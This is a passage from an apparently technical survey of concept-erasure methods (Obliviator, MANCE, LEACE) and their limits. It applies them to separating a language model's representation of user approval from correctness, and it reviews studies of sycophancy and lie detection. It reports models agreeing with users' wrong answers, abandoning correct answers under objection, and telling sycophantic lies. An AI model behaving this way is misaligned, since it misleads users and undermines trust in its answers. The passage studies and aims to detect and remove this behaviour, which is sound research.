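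Reducing HSIC alone could destroy everything in the representation, so Obliviator also tries to keep the new representation dependent on the original one. If labels for a second concept are available, it can preserve dependence on those too. It works in two alternating steps:

1. Train a network that weakens the dependence on the erased concept while preserving the other dependencies.
2. Select features of the result that vary strongly with the information to be kept and have no covariance with the erased concept.

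Obliviator erases a little more in each round, so Akbari and colleagues could plot how much accuracy on a second concept falls as erasure proceeds. Erasing gender from BERT's representations of biographies reduced accuracy on profession more when Obliviator did not use profession labels. The drop was smaller for newer models. With DeepSeek-LLM-7B and profession labels, accuracy on profession had fallen only mildly by the time accuracy on gender was near chance. The biographies were the same, so the difference between models came from their representations.

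On tweets labelled for sentiment and dialect, erasing dialect did more harm when the researchers sampled the tweets to make the two labels more strongly associated.

Obliviator has two drawbacks for the erase-and-test experiment. If it uses correctness labels to preserve correctness, finding that correctness survives is weak evidence that the two concepts are separate, as with SPLINCE. It can also change the length of the representation, which would then not fit the model's next layer.

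### An encoder and a decoder

*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (October 2026) describes a method that uses reconstruction quality to decide what to keep. An encoder turns the representation x into a new list of numbers, z, and a decoder tries to rebuild x from z and the concept's label. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the HSIC between z and the label. Because the decoder already receives the label, z can omit the concept but has to contain everything else needed to rebuild x.

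The paper proves that if the reconstruction is perfect and z is independent of the concept, no other representation that is computed from x and independent of the concept contains more information about x. Training may not meet these conditions. The theory also assumes that everything else in x is independent of the erased concept, which is false for approval and correctness in ordinary data.

The method preserved information about profession much better than Obliviator in BERT's representations of biographies. When gender accuracy was about 56%, profession accuracy was about 74% with the method, compared with 56% for Obliviator without profession labels and 61% with them. With DeepSeek's representations and a similar level of erasure, profession accuracy was 76% with the method and between 50% and 70% with Obliviator.

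The decoder can also rebuild a representation with a different label. In one experiment, the researchers shifted Qwen2.5-7B's final layer by the difference between its "non-toxic" and "toxic" reconstructions. The average toxicity of the model's text fell from 0.163 to 0.074, with a small loss of fluency. A researcher could similarly switch approval from one value to the other while the model runs. This would avoid giving the model a representation with no approval value, but it could still change properties correlated with approval.

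### Thirteen language models and a limit on damage

*MANCE*, from July 2026, compared erasers on 13 language models with 0.5 to 27 billion parameters. The erasers were applied to representations from each model's middle layer to remove three concepts, each paired with a correlated control concept that should survive. Gender was paired with profession, the safety of an answer with its helpfulness, and sycophancy with answer preference. Each of the 39 combinations of model and concept pair had 7,200 examples for fitting the eraser and 2,400 for testing.

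After each erasure, the researchers trained a fresh neural network with 128 hidden units to predict the erased concept. They defined leakage as the network's accuracy minus the accuracy of always guessing the most common label. They also trained a probe for the control concept before and after erasure and limited how far its accuracy could fall, because an eraser could otherwise remove all leakage by destroying the representation. For erasers that work in rounds, they reported the round with the least leakage among those within the limit.

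The table gives average leakage in percentage points and, in brackets, the number of settings in which the eraser stayed within the limit. CovMatch is a linear projection that deletes the two directions along which the classes' covariance matrices differ most.

| Eraser | Control may lose 1 point | Control may lose 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| LEACE | 18.3 (38) | 18.6 (39) |
| INLP | 14.1 (38) | 13.7 (39) |
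| LEACE and CovMatch | 9.6 (30) | 8.9 (38) |
| Obliviator | 4.3 (39) | 4.0 (39) |
| MANCE | 5.3 (35) | 1.8 (39) |
| LEACE, then MANCE | 1.4 (38) | 0.7 (39) |
| LEACE and CovMatch, then MANCE | 1.6 (33) | 0.0 (38) |

LEACE left substantial nonlinear leakage, and CovMatch removed about half of it, so differences in spread between the classes account for much of the leakage. CovMatch can also delete more than necessary. In the exclusive-or example, the two classes' covariances differ along both diagonals, so CovMatch deletes the whole representation, although deleting x₂ alone would be enough.

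The comparison favours erasers with many rounds over LEACE, which has only one, because the researchers chose the best round using the same test examples on which they reported leakage. The figures for Obliviator are also inconsistent. Another comparison in the same paper lists only 13 settings in which Obliviator stayed within the one-point limit, and reports no leakage in those.

Gender was the hardest concept to erase because it is closely tied to profession. LEACE and CovMatch together left 14.8 points of leakage on gender, and the best variant of MANCE reduced this to 1.0. That variant brought gender to chance in only 3 of the 13 models when the control was allowed to lose one point, but in 12 when it was allowed to lose five. For safety, leakage fell from 11.5 points to 0.2. Sycophancy needed no nonlinear method, because after LEACE and CovMatch the fresh probe scored 56.3%, compared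 with 56.0% for a constant guess.

Sycophancy is the closest of the three to this section's approval concept, so its result is encouraging for the linear test. Approval could still be harder to erase in another dataset, because the leakage depends on the model's representations, the examples and how people label the concept.

### Editing along the manifold

MANCE rests on the idea that natural representations occupy only a manifold, a small, curved part of the available space. An edit that moves a representation out of this region may damage unlabelled concepts. MANCE therefore moves each representation only in directions in which similar natural representations vary. Each of its 60 rounds has four steps.

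1. Find how the output of a nonlinear probe for the concept changes as the representation moves. The method trains a new probe every eight rounds.
2. Find the nearest unedited representations and the main directions in which they differ from one another.
3. Keep only the part of the probe's direction that lies along those directions, giving more weight to the ones with more natural variation.
4. Move the representation to reduce its component along the result, by no more than a tenth of the average distance to its neighbours.

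A test of the manifold idea removed the restriction on directions and let the edits move anywhere in the space. This version began with the same steps, LEACE and CovMatch. It left 5.7 points of leakage and met the one-point limit in 20 settings, compared with 1.6 points and 33 settings for the full method. With the five-point limit, it left 10.0 points.

This supports restricting the edit, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of the manifold, because the unrestricted version also used a single step size instead of the separate distance limit for each representation. Some of its extra damage may have come from steps that were too large.

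The low leakage figures also depend on the choice of reader. MANCE trains against neural-network probes, and the final test uses another one. Kernel erasers fail to transfer, which suggests testing MANCE's output with other kinds of classifier too.

Strong correlation still limits the method. In the test on facial attributes, the best variant met the one-point limit for only 19 of the 40 attributes when the most correlated ones served as controls.

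### The price of perfect erasure

Part of the damage is unavoidable for any method. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) measures it with entropy, the average uncertainty about a quantity in bits. Let Z be a representation computed from X without access to the label A. If Z contains no information about A, then the information it retains about X is at most H(X | A), the uncertainty about X that remains when A is known. The proof has two steps:

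I(Z; X) = I(Z; A) + I(Z; X | A) = I(Z; X | A) ≤ H(X | A).

Here I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The first equality holds because Z depends on A only through X, and the second because I(Z; A) is zero.

The paper proposes an eraser that reaches this limit when the groups' distributions are the same apart from a relabelling of the representations. It assumes a finite number of possible representations, each occurring in only one group. The eraser matches representations that are equally common in their groups and replaces them with the same new value.

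An eraser that retains the most information overall can still remove all information about the concept under test. In the 100 invented answers, approval and correctness agree 90 times. If a representation shows only which of the four combinations an answer belongs to, the eraser merges the 45 approved correct answers with the 45 disapproved incorrect ones, and merges the two groups of five. The result retains 0.47 of the original 1.47 bits but no information about correctness, because half of the answers in each merged group are correct.

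Other perfect erasers can keep some of that information, but none can support more than 60% accuracy on these answers. After perfect erasure, any rule for guessing correctness must label the same share t of approved and disapproved answers "correct". Only 10% of approved answers are incorrect, so the rule's accuracy on approved answers is at most t + 0.1. Only 10% of disapproved answers are correct, so its accuracy on disapproved answers is at most 0.1 + (1 − t). These two limits average 0.6, whatever the value of t.

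If both labels are balanced and agree on a share q of answers, where q is at least one half, the limit is 1.5 − q. It is 75% when the labels agree on three-quarters of the answers. When they are independent, it is 100%, which is no restriction. The limit holds however the network stores the concepts.

The same calculation can detect information about approval that remains after erasure. In the earlier network with separate axes, a correctness probe still had 66% accuracy after LEACE. This exceeds 60%, so the erased representation must still have contained information about approval. This check doesn't require knowing what form the remaining information takes.

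### Encodings that no probe finds

Researchers can test a representation only with probes someone has thought to train. The exclusive-or example is a simple cipher, with approval as the message and length as the key. Without length, x₂ is independent of approval, so no probe can recover approval from x₂ alone.

A harder version could use the product of the signs of 50 numbers as the key. A reader with this rule built in could recover approval exactly, but a probe trained on a realistic number of examples would be unlikely to learn it. A later layer could use the hidden concept if its weights already implemented the rule. There is no obvious reason ordinary training would produce such an encoding, but because it is possible, a failed probe cannot prove that a concept is absent.

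*LEACE* states that if no probe can predict a concept, the model cannot use it either, provided the probes are expressive enough relative to the model. Linear probes are not expressive enough for a deep network.

### Do the leftovers matter?

The case for linear erasure is that networks seem to use mostly linear features. *LEACE* cites interpretability research that usefully describes networks as storing features in linear subspaces, and suggests that nonlinear methods may therefore be unnecessary. If a model could read approval from a simple direction during training, there was little pressure for it to learn a more complicated method. The sycophancy result in *MANCE* fits this view, as does a test in *Kernelized Concept Erasure* of how strongly word embeddings associate male and female names with science and art. Erasure with a linear kernel reduced this association from 1.56 to 0.74, about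 as much as erasure with any nonlinear kernel, although neural networks could still recover gender.

The layers after the edit are nonlinear, so they may still be able to use information that linear erasure leaves behind. A network with one hidden layer recovered gender almost perfectly after kernel erasure, and each block of a language model contains a larger network of that kind. The model does not need to have learned a special rule for this information, because its ordinary operations may make it linearly readable again, as happened with part of speech in BERT.

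Neither argument settles the question for a particular model, because a probe's success does not show that the model uses the same information. A more direct test would compare the model's behaviour after linear and nonlinear erasure. If nonlinear erasure changes the behaviour further, and a control edit of similar size does not have the same effect, the model may use the information that linear erasure leaves behind. *MANCE* does not provide this evidence, because its experiments measured the models' representations, not their answers.

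In the probe test, the effect of nonlinear traces of approval depends on how the researcher reads correctness. Suppose that a layer contains information about correctness only through approval. The mean representation of correct answers is then a weighted average of the approved and disapproved means, and so is the mean for incorrect answers. LEACE makes the approved and disapproved means equal, so the correct and incorrect means become equal too. A linear probe trained by minimising a convex loss then does no better than a constant guess. Purely nonlinear traces of approval therefore cannot make correctness appear to survive when the researcher uses such a probe.

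A nonlinear correctness probe can appear to find a separate concept of correctness after LEACE when it is using approval. If the layer stores approval only in the spread of x, a probe that computes x² labels 90 of the 100 invented answers correctly, both before and after LEACE.

A layer's representation of correctness can depend on approval even if a linear probe still recovers correctness after LEACE erases approval. Suppose that x is 1 for approved correct answers, −1 for approved incorrect answers and 0 for all disapproved answers, with the four combinations equally common. Approval is already linearly guarded, so LEACE changes nothing, and a linear probe for correctness keeps its 75% accuracy. But the layer represents correctness only for approved answers. Testing the probe separately on each approval group would reveal this, because its accuracy would be 100% on approved answers and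 50% on disapproved ones.

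## Erasure tests on sycophancy, agreement and truth in language models

Several studies have tested whether language models separate agreeing with a user from being right. Some erase a concept, but most use steering, which adds a direction to a model's activations to strengthen or weaken a behaviour.

### Sycophantic and genuine agreement

Vennemeyer and colleagues gave models simple questions, such as 18 − 12, along with an answer the user believed. A response could agree or disagree with the user, and it could be correct or incorrect. Agreement was sycophantic if the user's answer was wrong and genuine if it was right. Responses also varied independently in whether they praised the user. To avoid mistaking ignorance for sycophancy, the researchers kept only questions the model answered reliably when the user stated no belief.

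Each behaviour was represented at each layer by the main direction shared across nine datasets of arithmetic and simple facts. In each dataset, the direction was the mean difference in activations between responses that showed the behaviour and all other responses. In Qwen3-30B, the cosine between the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement was about 0.99 in layers 2 to 10. It fell to about 0.07 by layer 25 and rose somewhat after layer 30. The praise direction had a cosine below 0.2 with both agreement directions at every layer. Four other models showed a similar pattern.

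A cosine near zero does not require a special direction for sycophancy. Suppose that a layer stores agreement on one axis with strength α and correctness on a perpendicular axis with strength β, and that the four combinations are equally common. Sycophantic agreement then lies at (α, −β) and genuine agreement at (α, β), and their mean differences point the same way. The cosine is

(α² − β²)/(α² + β²).

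It is 1 if the layer stores only agreement and 0 if the layer stores agreement and correctness equally strongly. A fall from 0.99 to 0.07 would occur if the strength of correctness grew from 7% to 93% of the strength of agreement. The result is therefore good evidence that later layers distinguish agreement from correctness, but weaker evidence that sycophancy has its own mechanism.

The steering results also fit this two-axis account. In Qwen3-30B, steering along the sycophantic direction changed the rate of sycophantic agreement by an average of 16.6 percentage points across layers, while no other behaviour changed by more than 1.0 point on average. The direction pushes the model towards both agreement and error. These two effects both favour the user's answer when the user is wrong, but they oppose each other when the user is right, so genuine agreement hardly changes.

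The effects were smaller on harder questions that the researchers had not filtered for whether the model knew the answers. Steering against sycophantic agreement reduced agreement with misinformation from 49.8% to 45.3% and agreement with true claims from 6.2% to 6.0%.

Vennemeyer and colleagues also ran an erasure test, in which they projected out all of one behaviour's directions and then scored each behaviour along its original direction. When they removed the directions for sycophantic agreement, its AUROC fell to between 0.44 and 0.55. This drop is largely automatic, because the direction used for scoring lies in the deleted subspace. The other behaviours remained readable in later layers, which is more informative. In the first ten layers, removing genuine agreement also made sycophantic agreement harder to detect, as expected if those layers store little besides agreement. The researchers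 did not train new probes on the edited activations, so the test does not show that the erased behaviour had become linearly unreadable.

*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) erases correctness itself, which a test of approval and correctness needs as a positive control. In five models, R-LACE reduced the AUROC of correctness from 0.77–0.94 to about 0.50. After 32 rounds of INLP, the AUROC was still 0.58–0.75, so a researcher who used INLP for the positive control could wrongly conclude that correctness is hard to erase.

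### General and specific directions for truth

Correctness may not be a single concept either. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) tested five kinds of truth: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. In Llama-3.3-70B, probes trained on one kind worked well on the others but had an AUROC of only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies. A single probe trained on all the datasets worked on every one, so a model can have a shared direction even when narrowly trained probes fail to transfer.

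To collect sycophantic lies, the researchers asked the model science questions, then repeated them with a user who claimed expertise and stated an answer. They counted a reply as a lie if the model dropped its original answer for the user's. In the matching honest case, the user stated the answer the model had already given. The model agrees with the user in both cases, so a probe cannot separate them by detecting agreement. But the model's reply contradicts its original answer exactly when the user's claim does, so a probe could be detecting that the user is wrong rather than that the model is lying. This may be one reason for the poor transfer.

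Ying and colleagues used LEACE to erase one kind of truth at a time and then retrained the probes. Probes for the erased kind fell to chance accuracy, while probes for the other kinds still worked on their own data. Some of these probes no longer transferred to kinds of truth they had worked on before, which suggests that different groups of truth types share different directions. In the test of approval and correctness, an eraser fitted on one kind of question may therefore leave the model's representation of correctness intact for other kinds.

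A second experiment, stratified INLP, looked for the most general and the most specific directions:

1. Train a probe on all domains, remove its direction, and repeat. This gives directions that work everywhere.
2. Do the same for groups of domains, to remove what only some of them share.
3. Run INLP separately on each domain. The directions it finds now should be specific to that domain.

Most of the directions from the last step worked well on their own domain and were near chance on the others. The experiment shows that both general and specific directions exist, but the number of shared directions is less certain. The main text describes removing 14, while the appendix gives 21 in one place and 22 in another.

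To compare two probes with weights w₁ and w₂, the researchers used a cosine weighted by the covariance matrix Σ of the test data:

w₁ᵀΣw₂ / √(w₁ᵀΣw₁ · w₂ᵀΣw₂).

The correlation between the two probes' scores explained 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred between datasets, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. For least-squares probes fitted on the same data, this correlation equals cos θ in the sin²θ rule.

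Chat training seems to make models represent sycophantic lies less like other falsehoods. Probes trained on four of the truth types reached an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the base versions of the 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter Llama models, but only 0.59 and 0.62 in the chat versions. In Qwen models, the difference appeared only with stronger regularisation.

The general direction was also less useful for steering, though the effects were small. On 1,024 factual questions, steering Llama-3.1-8B along domain-specific directions raised the log-probability of the right answer relative to a wrong one by 0.05 on average, while steering along the general direction lowered it by 0.07.

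### Steering against agreement

Steering can also affect two kinds of agreement unequally. In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, Buchan (2026) presented Llama-3-8B with both sides of each topic, such as "the Earth is flat" and "the Earth is round". A model that agrees with both sides of a question of taste is probably deferring to the user. Buchan then steered the model along the mean difference between disagreement and agreement.

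Intervening along the steering direction reduced sycophantic agreement by 88.9% from a baseline of 93.2%, and agreement with established facts by 14.3% from a baseline of 95.7%. The gap between the two reductions was 74.6 percentage points, compared with 7.3 for a random direction. The two kinds of agreement occupied different subspaces, but the steering direction overlapped both about equally, with a ratio of 0.90 to 0.97.

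Buchan suggests that the difference arises later, as the model generates its answer. The model's odds of agreeing before steering may instead have been much higher for the facts. Buchan sampled 20 responses per statement, which is too few to distinguish a 99% chance of agreeing from a 99.999% chance. If steering lowers the log-odds of agreement by 5 in both cases, a 99% chance falls to 40%, while a 99.999% chance stays above 99%. Steering by the same amount along a single agreement direction could therefore produce a large gap in behaviour. Measuring the probabilities of "yes" and "no" directly would test this explanation.

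The size of the effect also depended on the prompt. With weaker steering, agreement with facts fell by 3% when the prompt described a casual chat between friends, and by 30% when it was neutral.

*Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a double dissociation. It compares a direction for truthful answers with a direction for sycophancy, defined as abandoning a correct answer after the user objects. Within attention heads, the units that make up attention layers, the average cosine similarity between the two directions was −0.22. In Gemma-3-4B, steering along the truthful direction improved accuracy but hardly changed how often the model gave in. Steering along the sycophancy direction reduced the rate of giving in from 40.7% to 34.4%, with little effect on the accuracy of first answers. In Llama-3.2-3B, it reduced the rate from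 51.7% to 25.0%, although steering along random directions also reduced it to 42.7%.

Probes on whole layers of Gemma-3-4B were up to 99.6% accurate at detecting when the model gave in to the user, but steering the model with them had almost no effect. Part of that accuracy may come from wording, because the dialogues included the model's second answer, and in the published example the model apologises when it gives in.

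### Projecting out the user's stated belief

Hassani, Abbas and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment closer to erasure in *THESIS-MoE*. They derived a belief direction by comparing activations for the same question and supplied answer, with and without a statement of the user's belief. Holding the answer fixed keeps its identity out of the direction. They then edited three mixture-of-experts models, which send each word through a few of many small subnetworks. One edit subtracted a fixed amount along the belief direction. The other, a projection, subtracted an amount proportional to the activation's component along that direction.

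The table shows how much of the belief's effect on answers each edit removed. It also gives the models' scores on mathematics (GSM8K) and general knowledge (MMLU) after each edit, as a percentage of their original scores.

| Model and edit | Belief effect removed | Mathematics kept | General knowledge kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE, fixed subtraction | 42% | 72% | 92% |
| OLMoE, projection | 77% | 100% | 86% |
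| Qwen1.5-MoE, fixed subtraction | 31% | 65% | 93% |
| Qwen1.5-MoE, projection | 87% | 92% | 85% |
| Granite, fixed subtraction | 38% | 75% | 99% |
| Granite, projection | 60% | 103% | 80% |

The projection removed more of the effect and preserved mathematics better, but it harmed general knowledge more. A random projection of the same size would help show whether this harm is specific to the user's belief. The researchers tried strengths from 1 to 10, and any strength above 1 reverses the component instead of deleting it, so the results don't describe pure erasure.

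### When there is no usable direction to erase

Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, looked for signs that a model would give in to an objection before it began its second answer. Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B replaced a correct answer with a wrong one after 41.8% and 43.1% of objections, respectively. In a pilot with 52 episodes from 13 questions, a mean-difference probe for predicting these changes had an AUROC of 0.81 on the data used to fit it, but 0.53, close to chance, on held-out questions.

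With the full dataset, the best scores on unseen questions were 0.58 for Qwen and 0.55 for Llama, below the 0.70 that the researchers set in advance as the minimum for a usable direction. Only Qwen's score exceeded the threshold they derived from shuffled labels, and only slightly. The same method detected whether the user had objected with an AUROC of 1.000. This positive control shows that the method works, but not that it could detect a weak signal, because an objection is plainly visible in the text.

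The researchers had planned to run an ablation only if they found a usable direction. They found none, so they did not run one. The same rule would help in the approval test. If a probe cannot detect approval at a layer, an eraser fitted there deletes mostly noise, and the survival of correctness would be little evidence that the two concepts are separate.

Objections and stated opinions may also work through different mechanisms. Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, copied the outputs of individual attention heads between runs with and without a stated opinion. In Llama-3.1-8B, 8 of the top 10 early heads that carried the opinion were the same whether the user named an answer or described it. When the user only asked "Are you sure?", the overlap fell to 4 of 10, and some of the other heads appeared to suppress the original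 answer. An eraser trained on stated opinions might therefore not remove deference to vague objections.

The same experiments suggest where to erase the user's opinion. At about layer 12, the opinion began to influence the position where the model produces its answer, and from layer 17 onwards the model retrieved the answer. An edit between those layers could remove the opinion before it affects retrieval, but a correctness probe might detect little that early.

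### Decorrelated data as an alternative

A researcher can also separate two concepts by changing the data instead of the activations. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, built three test sets in which truth conflicts with another concept.

- **Likelihood:** The prompt contains wrongly answered questions and a scoring rule that rewards false answers, so the model comes to expect another false answer.
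- **Persona belief:** The prompt describes a character who privately believes something false, such as 7 × 6 = 13, without telling the model to express that belief.
- **Compliance:** The prompt asks for an answer in square brackets. The wrong answer has square brackets and the right one has round brackets.

A probe that tracks the competing concept scores below chance on such data, while one that has learned nothing scores at chance. The researchers also trained a probe on ordinary true and false statements mixed with questions that came with an instruction to answer falsely. This mix weakens the correlation of truth with compliance and with likelihood. The new probe passed all three tests, but von Klinski and colleagues expect that other confounders remain.

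For approval and correctness, the equivalent test set would contain only liked wrong answers and disliked correct ones, and the training set would contain all four combinations in equal numbers. In the invented network with a separate axis for each concept, a correctness probe trained on balanced data uses only the correctness axis and reaches an R² of 0.80. In a network that stores only approval, the same probe performs at chance. Balanced data can therefore show, without erasure, whether correctness can be decoded separately from approval.

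But a probe trained on balanced data can still respond to approval. In the earlier example of independent concepts on directions with a cosine of 0.8, the best correctness probe uses the number that contains both concepts, so changing approval alone moves the probe's score about a third as far as changing correctness does. Erasing approval removes this dependence. Erasure inside the running model can also test whether the model uses approval, which no choice of probe data can do. A researcher can combine the two methods by fitting the eraser on the balanced data.

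### A test with three concepts

An assistant's answer can be correct and welcome without helping the user. Adding user benefit as a third concept gives eight combinations.

| Approved | Correct | Beneficial | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | A clear explanation of how to treat a minor burn |
| Yes | Yes | No | A finished essay for a student who needed the practice |
| Yes | No | Yes | A made-up statistic that persuades a willing smoker to quit |
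| Yes | No | No | Agreement that antibiotics cure colds |
| No | Yes | Yes | An unwelcome correction to a budget |
| No | Yes | No | An accurate answer too technical to act on |
| No | No | Yes | A refusal that gives a wrong reason but prevents a payment to a fraudster |
| No | No | No | A rude and false reply |

None of the studies described above tests all three concepts together. Vennemeyer and colleagues vary correctness and praise independently, but their data has no label for user benefit.

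1. **Label answers and fill every combination.** If each pair of labels agrees on 90% of answers and all three are balanced, six of the eight combinations each contain only 2.5% of the data. Getting 1,000 answers for each of them takes about 40,000 ordinary answers, or deliberate writing of the rare kinds.
2. **Erase within strata.** The researcher removes the approval signal separately within each combination of correctness and benefit, which deletes up to four directions. To erase approval and benefit together, the researcher treats their four combinations as one label and erases it within each value of correctness, which deletes up to six. The random controls have to match these numbers and the size of the edit.
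3. **Test every order.** Erasing each concept and testing the other two gives six tests, and erasing each pair and testing the remaining concept gives three more. Within strata, the proportional loss need not be the same in both directions, so reversing a test can add information that ordinary LEACE does not provide.
4. **Train new probes on separate data.** These should include a nonlinear probe for the erased concept. In *MANCE*, for example, nonlinear probes for sycophancy still averaged 69.3% accuracy after LEACE alone, well above a constant guess. The researcher can then compare each result with the possible outcomes of the two-concept test.
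5. **Measure behaviour.** The researcher writes pairs of answers that differ in only one concept and records the log-odds that the model prefers one to the other. Erasing approval should reduce the preference for approved answers but leave the preferences for correct and beneficial ones unchanged. Erasing correctness or benefit should affect its own pairs in the same way.

If a researcher erases two concepts in sequence and refits LEACE after the first erasure, the order makes no difference, because both orders give the smallest edit that removes both concepts. But if the researcher fits both erasers on the original activations, the second concept usually remains linearly readable. The first edit changes the direction in which that concept's class means differ, so the second eraser deletes the wrong direction.

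### Labels that people dispute

People can disagree about how to apply all three labels. Approval can mean an immediate rating or a judgement after the user has acted on the answer. Correctness is clear for arithmetic but not for much of the advice people seek. It is also hard to tell whether praise is sycophantic. Vennemeyer and colleagues treat all praise in their data as sycophantic because they see no objective standard for when praise is deserved.

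User benefit is the most disputed label. It depends on the time period, on who judges it, and on what the user would have done without the answer. For example, the finished essay in the table helps a student meet a deadline but harms the student's learning. Most of the design depends on this label, including the eight combinations, the strata, the benefit eraser and the pairs that differ only in benefit. The basic test, which erases approval and then measures correctness, does not.

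If this label contains errors, balancing the dataset can create a correlation between approval and real benefit that did not exist before. Suppose that half of approved answers and half of disapproved ones really help the user, but raters copy the approval label for one answer in five and label the rest correctly. They will mark 60% of approved answers and 40% of disapproved ones as beneficial. If the researcher then balances the data using these labels, only 42% of the approved answers will really be beneficial, compared with 58% of the disapproved ones.

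As one safeguard, researchers can label benefit in two ways and run the whole test with each set of labels. For example, experts could rate benefit without knowing how the user reacted, and researchers could follow up with the user some weeks later. If the results differ, the conclusion about benefit depends on how benefit is defined.
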